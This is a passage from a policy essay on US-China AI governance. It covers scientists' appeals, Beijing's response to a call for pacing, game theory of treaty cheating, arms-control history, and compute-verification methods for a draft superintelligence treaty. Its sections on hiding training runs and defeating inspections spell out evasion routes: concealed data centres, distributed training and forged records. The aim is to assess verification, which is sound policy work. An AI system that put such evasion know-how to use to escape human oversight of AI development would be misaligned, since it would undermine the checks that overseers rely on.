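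The Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted an international summit in Washington in 2015, whose organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. That norm didn't stop He, but it meant that Chinese scientists, who condemned him as foreign scientists had, could accuse him of breaking a rule their own academy had helped to write.

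The protest probably wasn't decisive. The scandal had embarrassed the Chinese government worldwide, and it might well have changed the law without hearing from its scientists. The government also gave up little by changing the law, since no army or major industry depended on gene-edited babies. It expects AI to drive economic growth and has an obvious military interest in the technology, so it would want much stronger reasons before restricting AI.

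### Chinese signatures on AI appeals

Chinese scientists have also signed open letters about the dangers of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Zhang also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, along with Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

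Since October 2023, some of these scientists have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which resemble the Pugwash meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, in Venice, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for measures to keep advanced systems under human control. Chinese officials can't easily dismiss these statements as American, because Chinese scientists helped write them.

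The government also listens to some of the Chinese participants. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that began work in February 2025. Its leading figures include Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that soon after the network was founded, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people and called for attention to "existential risks".

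Yao may have developed these worries by reading the published research rather than from foreign colleagues. But the joint statements gave Chinese scientists specific demands to take to their government, and evidence that leading foreign experts shared them. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. The timing suggests the statements may have had some influence, though many other advisers were recommending something similar.

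There is better evidence that these scientists are heard than that they have changed what Chinese laboratories do. Neither they nor the network has slowed a Chinese developer. Singer and colleagues found that the network mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not seem designed to test frontier models itself.

Ordinary scientific contact between the two countries has also weakened. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. They compared the number of papers with authors in both countries to the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. American and Chinese scientists wrote more papers together over time, but after 2000 the total fell further and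 further below the expected number. The same was true of how often American and Chinese scientists cited each other.

A few well-connected scientists can meet even if thousands of others don't. Pugwash started with only 22 people. France, Canada and Japan, which have grown closer to both the US and China in AI research, could also host meetings that would be awkward in Washington or Beijing. Unofficial US-China talks already cover military AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have been meeting since 2019, and their work helps inform official discussions. Two participants recently proposed limits on AI attacks against nuclear command systems, but neither government has endorsed them.

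### How Beijing answered the call for pacing

Amodei's September 2026 essay got a hostile reception in Beijing. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made his remark about "fearmongering" on 14 September, when a reporter asked about the essay. The day before, an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times had called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry saw "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony (Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026)).

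Amodei wanted to coordinate with other American companies. China Daily, another state paper, compared this to a club that writes its rules before deciding whom to invite (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Some of the commentary sounds like American objections to a slowdown, with the countries reversed. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

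All this is not a clean test of whether an appeal can work, because in the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also said that he wanted the American lead to be as large as possible. Any government would object to that, whatever it thought about pacing. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei wants to hold China back while accepting that pacing will eventually need its cooperation.

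Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, said more calmly that China worries security may be "used as a tool to restrict its technological development". He also thinks that both powers are developing "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks", which makes cooperation more urgent (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*). A government can fear AI and also suspect the motives of a foreign company that warns about it.

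Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal without denying the danger he described, and even the newspapers that attacked the proposal accepted part of his warning. The Global Times argued in an editorial that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control" (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). China Daily called for cooperation wherever neither country could manage the consequences alone. On the day Guo spoke, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its latest safety framework, which covers many of the risks that worry Amodei.

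The essay may have done more damage among Chinese researchers. Stan cites Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, as noting that China's open-source developers are Anthropic's commercial rivals. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that was widely shared in China. Liu is sad that he expects AI to match him at his specialised programming within a year, but he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He also writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Liu published his post on 13 September and may not have been responding to the essay, but someone who distrusts Anthropic this much is unlikely to pass its warnings on to his government.

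Other readers in China don't share the fear. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many regard warnings of an AI apocalypse as remote and Western, and are confident that the state could shut the AI down, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says the government sees AI as closer to electricity or cars than to "a 'god-in-a-box'". He also says that high-profile incidents and rapid gains in capability have made AI a higher priority for Beijing. News of real accidents is probably more persuasive in China than any open letter.

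A clearer test would be an appeal that asked both countries for the same thing and didn't include sanctions on either. The 2023 extinction statement comes close, and Chinese professors signed it. An October 2026 Global Times commentary, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, supports "reciprocal constraints" and suggests starting with arrangements for reporting incidents and testing whether agents exceed their permissions. The same newspaper had attacked Amodei, so the terms of a proposal seem to matter to at least some Chinese commentators. But this support was easy to express, since nobody has asked China to accept a specific limit on reciprocal terms.

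Amodei could defend including chip controls in his proposal. American officials already say that a slowdown would help China, and they could have dismissed a proposal without controls even more easily. Asking for controls therefore made sense if he mainly wanted to persuade Washington, but it was harmful if he also wanted support from Chinese scientists. A single essay can hardly win over both groups. Joint statements by scientists from the two countries are better suited to an audience in Beijing, and companies that want chip controls can ask for them separately.

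### Whether Western governments listen

Western scientists have not had much success with Western governments either, so Beijing can raise its own version of the objection. A month before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the United States must prove that its own AI companies are subject to safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks could take place (Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)). The demand may have been a bargaining tactic, but it is also reasonable, because a country that won't regulate its own laboratories is in a weak position to ask others to.

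The first letters got some attention. No laboratory paused because of the March 2023 letter, but in September of that year Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address. In October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. In November, Britain held a summit on AI safety and invited China. ChatGPT's sudden success would have led governments to do something about AI without the letters, but the letters helped to put catastrophic risks on the agenda, beside more familiar worries about jobs and privacy. The effect in Washington didn't last, as Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

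The 2026 appeals have done worse so far. Trump dismissed them, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety (Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Qi cites Johnson as saying that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but officials had been planning to discuss AI safety before Amodei published anything.

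A letter can't lead the American government to make China an offer if the government ignores its own scientists. This is a serious weakness of the July letter, which relies almost entirely on that government. But the problem lies in American politics rather than in China, and American voters and legislators could change it. Politicians who cite China's indifference as a reason to ignore the letters help make them fail.

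An open letter can be worth writing even if it has only a small effect, because it slows nobody down and so doesn't reduce the United States' lead. In the earlier example, an agreement cut the total risk of catastrophe from 19 to 9.75 per cent. If a campaign by scientists raised the chance of that agreement from 20 to 25 per cent, it would lower the expected risk by about half a percentage point. A strict domestic law lowered it by 7.2 points in the same example, so a government that could pass such a law should not rely on a letter instead. A campaign could also add half a point of risk, and the scientists might never know, if it made Beijing suspicious enough to reduce the chance of an agreement from 20 to 15 per cent.

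## Agreements with a state one does not trust

An agreement to limit AI can hold between two states that don't trust each other, contrary to the objection's last premise, that rivals would break any such agreement. It can hold if, for each state, the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating, and if the other side finds out before the cheater has won. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, similarly thought a treaty was verifiable enough if the United States would notice any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

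### When cheating doesn't pay

In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, each state gets 6 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose both have agreed to hold back, and one considers racing in secret. If it escapes notice, it gains 2. If the other side notices early and starts racing too, it loses 4. Call the gain G, the loss L and the chance of timely detection p. Cheating is a bad bet when

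p > G / (G + L),

which here means a detection chance above one third. Inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter them.

| What a secret racer expects | Gain if undetected | Loss if caught in time | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of catastrophe | None | – | None |
| 2% chance of catastrophe | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| No chance of catastrophe | 4 | 2 | 67% |
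| Racing alone brings dominance, worth 100 | 94 | 4 | 96% |

Someone who thinks the first state to build superintelligence will rule the world therefore needs almost perfect inspections, while someone who thinks racing is dangerous for the racer can accept much weaker ones, because on that view cheating would be foolish even if undetected. Amodei's suggestion of starting with narrow agreements makes sense on these figures, since a state gains less by cheating on one.

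A country that cheats loses mainly because the other side goes back to full speed. This loss would be greater for China, which would face a rival with about nine times its compute, than for the United States, which would face a much weaker competitor. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.

False alarms can also destroy an agreement. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other is cheating and starts racing again, the agreement has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. One purpose of inspections is to let an honest state show that it is complying.

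### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

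Neither the chance of detection nor the penalty was large enough to deter the Soviet leadership. Without inspections, states also could not see when others were complying. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

Treaties on nuclear missiles did better. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, and for 13 years each country kept inspectors outside a missile factory in the other. Satellites helped to monitor compliance with the 1972 limits on missile defence. In 1983, the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the Soviet Union eventually admitted was a violation. But inspections under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia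 in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

Inspections may not fully explain the successes, since governments are more willing to accept them in treaties they already mean to keep. Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked secretly on a bomb, partly in other buildings at a complex the inspectors knew well. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent with the evidence, but other governments failed to stop the country, and it tested a bomb 14 years later.

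Whether an AI agreement could work depends largely on how easily other states could detect a secret training run. It might be hard to hide, like a missile silo or a giant radar, or easy to pass off as legitimate work, like a germ laboratory that looks much like a vaccine factory.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It measures training by the total number of calculations, or operations. A training run of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, and one between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. Developers could keep using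 those models, but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its groups, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the system, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets.

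Governments could use the same kinds of inspection to enforce a milder agreement, such as one requiring developers to test large models before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such rules pose the same problem for inspectors, who have to establish that declared chips did what their owners say they did and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

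### Checking chips, buildings and people

A chip register would record each chip's serial number as it moved from the factory to a data centre. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips. A computer could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers both methods achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that the timing network would cost less than $1 million over several years.

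Inspectors can already visit data centres, count the chips and check their serial numbers, and they could do some of this by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection as relatively established, but it classes audits of how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer as novel.

Electricity meters and satellites can also detect large data centres today, because these draw a lot of power day and night and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Neither method shows what the chips are doing, since a climate simulation can use as much electricity as AI training.

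Inspectors could use the chips themselves to check compliance. An H100 already counts its operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

Devices outside the chips might be ready sooner, because technicians could add some of them to existing data centres. One kind would intercept the data passing between chips, and another would measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round both these devices and the mechanisms inside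 chips until researchers make substantial progress.

Training records could show whether a developer had broken a rule. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, describes how this might work.

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy.
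2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to that exact copy. Repeating parts of the training would show whether the record was genuine.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from an illegal training run, so they can leave most chips unchecked. Shavit estimates that, with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to check roughly 6,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^26 operations within a month of its end. For a run of about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, they would have to check 300,000 a year. He estimates that enforcing a limit of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than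 the IAEA had in 2021. Nobody has yet shown how to detect every forged record, and the method works only on chips that the inspectors know about.

People are another source of evidence. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying need no new technology. Pasechnik did more to expose the Soviet germ programme than any satellite. These methods work badly if the secret project is small and its members are loyal or frightened.

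| Method | State in 2026 | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term, with some sales records available now | Use chips sold before it began |
| Visits to data centres | Exists | Use a site nobody has declared |
| Satellites and power meters | Exist | Build small, or next to heavy industry |
| Devices attached to chips | Research | Tamper with them or feed them false data |
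| Metering inside chips | Research | Use older chips or physically alter new ones |
| Checks of training records | Research | Forge the record |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Exist | Keep the team small and loyal |

Several imperfect methods of detecting violations can be effective together. Six independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation would together have an 88 per cent chance. Real methods are less independent, since a government that hides a building carefully will also choose its staff carefully. A government that cheats can also choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors watch declared data centres closely but have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret one, the government can use a secret one and face only that 20 per cent chance of being caught.

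### Hiding a training run

Suppose a government wants to break an agreement by secretly training a model with 10^26 operations, the size above which California's law applies. In practice, an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so the government needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 15,800 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they use about 22 megawatts. The same calculation for smaller runs, with chips at the 2025 price, gives these figures:

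| Size of run | Chips for six months | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 15,800 | 22 MW | $490 million |
| 10^25 | 1,580 | 2.2 MW | $49 million |
| 10^24 | 158 | 0.2 MW | $5 million |

The largest AI training runs are easier to detect than the smallest, much as missile silos are easier to detect than germ laboratories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, provided nobody is trying to hide them. A building that holds 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd on a building that small. A site with 1,000 uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside.

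A lower threshold also covers more legitimate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a search wrongly flagged one legitimate site in a hundred, inspectors would have at most 13 false leads in the first group but up to 300 in the second. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt data centre.

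The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a government could also hide a data centre beside an aluminium smelter, whose power use would mask it. Hiding one under the sea may be possible too, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this is feasible on the scale frontier training needs. Koopmanschap and Barten think a well-hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s is possible. Satellites alone therefore can't rule out the 22-megawatt run, so inspectors would also need sales records and informants.

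A state that cheats could take two years instead of six months, using a quarter as many chips (about 4,000) and 5.5 megawatts of power. The building would be harder to spot, but an employee would have four times as long to reveal the violation.

### Thresholds that wear out

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations required falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 15,800 chips and 22 megawatts today would take about 5,300 chips and 7 megawatts after a year, which is below the satellite limit. After four years it would take about 195 chips and 0.3 megawatts, even if chips didn't improve. A single discovery can have the effect of about two years' progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed to about a seventh, by one estimate.

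This is why the draft treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to dangerous research, and they would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people do. They dislike these restrictions but think the treaty would soon fail without them. The restrictions are also the part of the treaty most like the ban on germ weapons, because a researcher can develop an idea with little equipment and inspectors can't easily distinguish a forbidden discovery from a permitted one.

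Distributed training is another difficulty. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, because that many chips would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 operations. But ten such clusters linked over the internet could do it in six months, and each would draw about as much power as a few homes with electric heating. The treaty forbids this, but inspectors would have to notice it. According to Ansari, companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and spreading a very large run over hundreds of sites would probably still be slow.

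A limit on training also misses some ways of making a model more capable. Developers can distil a stronger model or give an existing one more computing power when it answers a question. Ansari lists both as loopholes in rules based on training compute.

Other published drafts set the limit as high as 10^27, a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' limit. A high limit is easier to police today but leaves less room for error if dangerous abilities appear sooner than expected. One compromise is to set a low limit and accept that inspectors will miss small violations. That could be good enough by Nitze's test, because a state that secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations gains little when others already have models trained with far more, unless even a small run could produce something its makers can't control. With present methods, an agreement to limit the largest training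 runs for a few years looks much easier to check than a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Chips that are already out there

Sceptics can object that a register comes too late, because companies have already sold millions of chips. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is more than 60 times as many as the secret training run of 10^26 operations requires.

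Most of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has asked about. Collecting 15,800 of them in one place would take hundreds of purchases or a few very large ones, and someone might notice either. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up. At the price above, that is roughly 5,000 H100s, a third of what the large run needs but enough for 30 small ones. The existing stock is therefore a serious problem for a limit of 10^24 and a smaller one for a limit of 10^26. The problem will shrink as old chips fail, as long as new ones are entered in the register.

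A state could also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its registered chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues think destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade, but it would also end the safe uses of AI that they want to keep. They propose instead to gather the chips in a few places, where other countries could watch them and, if necessary, disable them. The threat of losing its chips might deter a weak country, but a nuclear power could threaten to retaliate. The main deterrent for the United States and China would therefore be that if one broke the agreement, the other would start racing again.

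### Inspection as espionage

An inspector who can find out whether a company has broken the rules may also learn how its models work. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought they would expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. AI companies, whose models a thief could copy, have at least as much to lose. The American and Chinese governments also use AI for intelligence and military work that they wouldn't willingly show a rival.

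Researchers have tried to design inspections that reveal less. Shavit suggests removing the parts that store data from selected chips and taking the chips to a neutral site, so that no foreign inspector has to enter the data centre. The hashes show whether a record matches a chip without revealing the model. The two sides could also repeat parts of the training on computers that both trust, though such computers don't exist yet. The draft treaty relies on simpler precautions, such as forbidding inspectors to take away data or storage devices.

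A register of data centres would also give an enemy a list of targets, though intelligence agencies probably already know where most of the large ones are. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their missiles under a treaty signed in 1991. The register would reveal more about smaller sites, which is another reason a low threshold is harder to agree on than a high one.

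Metering inside chips raises a problem because American companies design most of the best chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. The regulator would be very unlikely to accept an American chip that someone in Washington could switch off. Devices outside the chip are easier to agree on, since engineers from both countries can take one apart before anybody installs it.

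Rendall and colleagues' warning that AI is harder to count than missiles applies to what AI systems can do. But inspectors can count chips, and an agreement can limit what states do with them even if nobody knows exactly how capable the resulting models are. Such a limit will sometimes ban harmless models and allow dangerous ones.

### Whether there is time

By Ansari's figures, tamper-resistant metering inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. The 1991 missile treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear much sooner, within six to 12 months. Ansari adds that chip production may be less concentrated by the time the metering technology is ready, and registers would then miss more of the chips produced.

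Governments can reach agreements faster after a scare. The partial nuclear test ban was signed in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It came that quickly partly because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

An early AI agreement could make a similar choice and cover only the largest data centres. It could also use a cruder method and let inspectors have the power cut wherever they weren't satisfied, since it is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as a reliable last resort. It would cost the owners a great deal of money, and most verification research is an attempt to find a cheaper method.

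Much of that research doesn't require China's cooperation. The United States already wants to know where its exported chips are and who uses them, so it could try out video inspections, location checks and usage audits in South-east Asian data centres now. This would make the export controls easier to enforce even if no agreement were ever possible, and it would give inspectors methods that already worked if one became possible later.

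## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Inspections are useful only if governments agree to something worth inspecting. So far, the United States and China have agreed to nothing that limits how fast either develops AI.

The objection's last premise is that the United States and China could never reach an agreement that China would keep. The two countries have reached agreements on AI, but neither has made a promise that required a significant sacrifice. A state that has promised to hold talks, for example, gains almost nothing by cheating. These agreements therefore don't show whether either country would keep a more demanding promise.

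### Declarations that bind nobody

In November 2023, at a British summit on AI safety, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration is not a treaty, and nobody checks whether the signatories keep it. It led to further summits and to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and Chinese experts help advise.

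The two countries have since been less consistent about signing such texts.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
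| Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Summit declaration, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

In Paris, Britain refused to sign as well, complaining that the text was too vague about global governance and paid too little attention to national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. A year later, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on the use of AI in war. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their rivals remained unrestricted.

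China did not join three of the seven texts, and the United States did not join two, so this record does not show that China is unusually unwilling to sign. The record shows little else, because all seven texts are voluntary.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The following April, their foreign ministers agreed to hold the first talks between the two governments on AI, according to VOV World. The talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

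Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests instead that the two governments came to the talks with different aims. The Americans, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage specific risks. The Chinese treated the talks more like earlier ones on climate change, as a way to steady the whole relationship. If that is right, Chinese officials would have seen their complaints about chips as relevant to the talks, because the chip controls were one of the main things unsettling the relationship.

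In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise covers only that decision, so it is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A president could keep the promise and still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks both sides should weigh the possible benefits, so it wants them to agree on specific red lines instead.

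The Lima understanding has no inspections and probably required neither side to give anything up, since no government seems to want to let a computer start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued it as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but says they didn't seem particularly interested. He is defending his own project, but his account is supported by the fact that the next official talks on AI came in September 2026.

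### China's plans for the rest of the world

China has proposed more international arrangements for governing AI than the United States has. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race". Three days later, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there.

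The plan combines safety measures, such as risk assessment and common technical standards, with help for developing countries, more computing infrastructure and support for open-source AI. It sets no limit on the size or abilities of any model and creates no obligations. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, by July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in setting global AI rules, as Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position suits China, which has many friends in the General Assembly, but it could also be useful. Countries that would never join an American-led arrangement might accept common standards from a body that China had helped to build. But most of them have no frontier developers,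 so their membership would do little about the most dangerous models unless China accepted the same rules for its own models.

### Alarm over Mythos

The US government became interested in talks again in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because hackers could have exploited it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, says many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

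After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed the plan but gave no date or topics. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" on how to proceed, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This was a sensible place to start, because a criminal group with a model like Mythos would threaten both countries, and neither would gain an advantage over the other by stopping it.

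The alarm changed what Washington was willing to discuss much more than it changed Washington's goals. In June, a month after promising the protocol, Bessent said the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men are senior and meet often, so the dialogue is less likely to lapse than the one in Geneva. But in May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, and trade talks are where chips are most likely to come up.

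Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at the White House later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical and only a few lines long. Each government promises to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and claims that both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

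Neither government promised restraint. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

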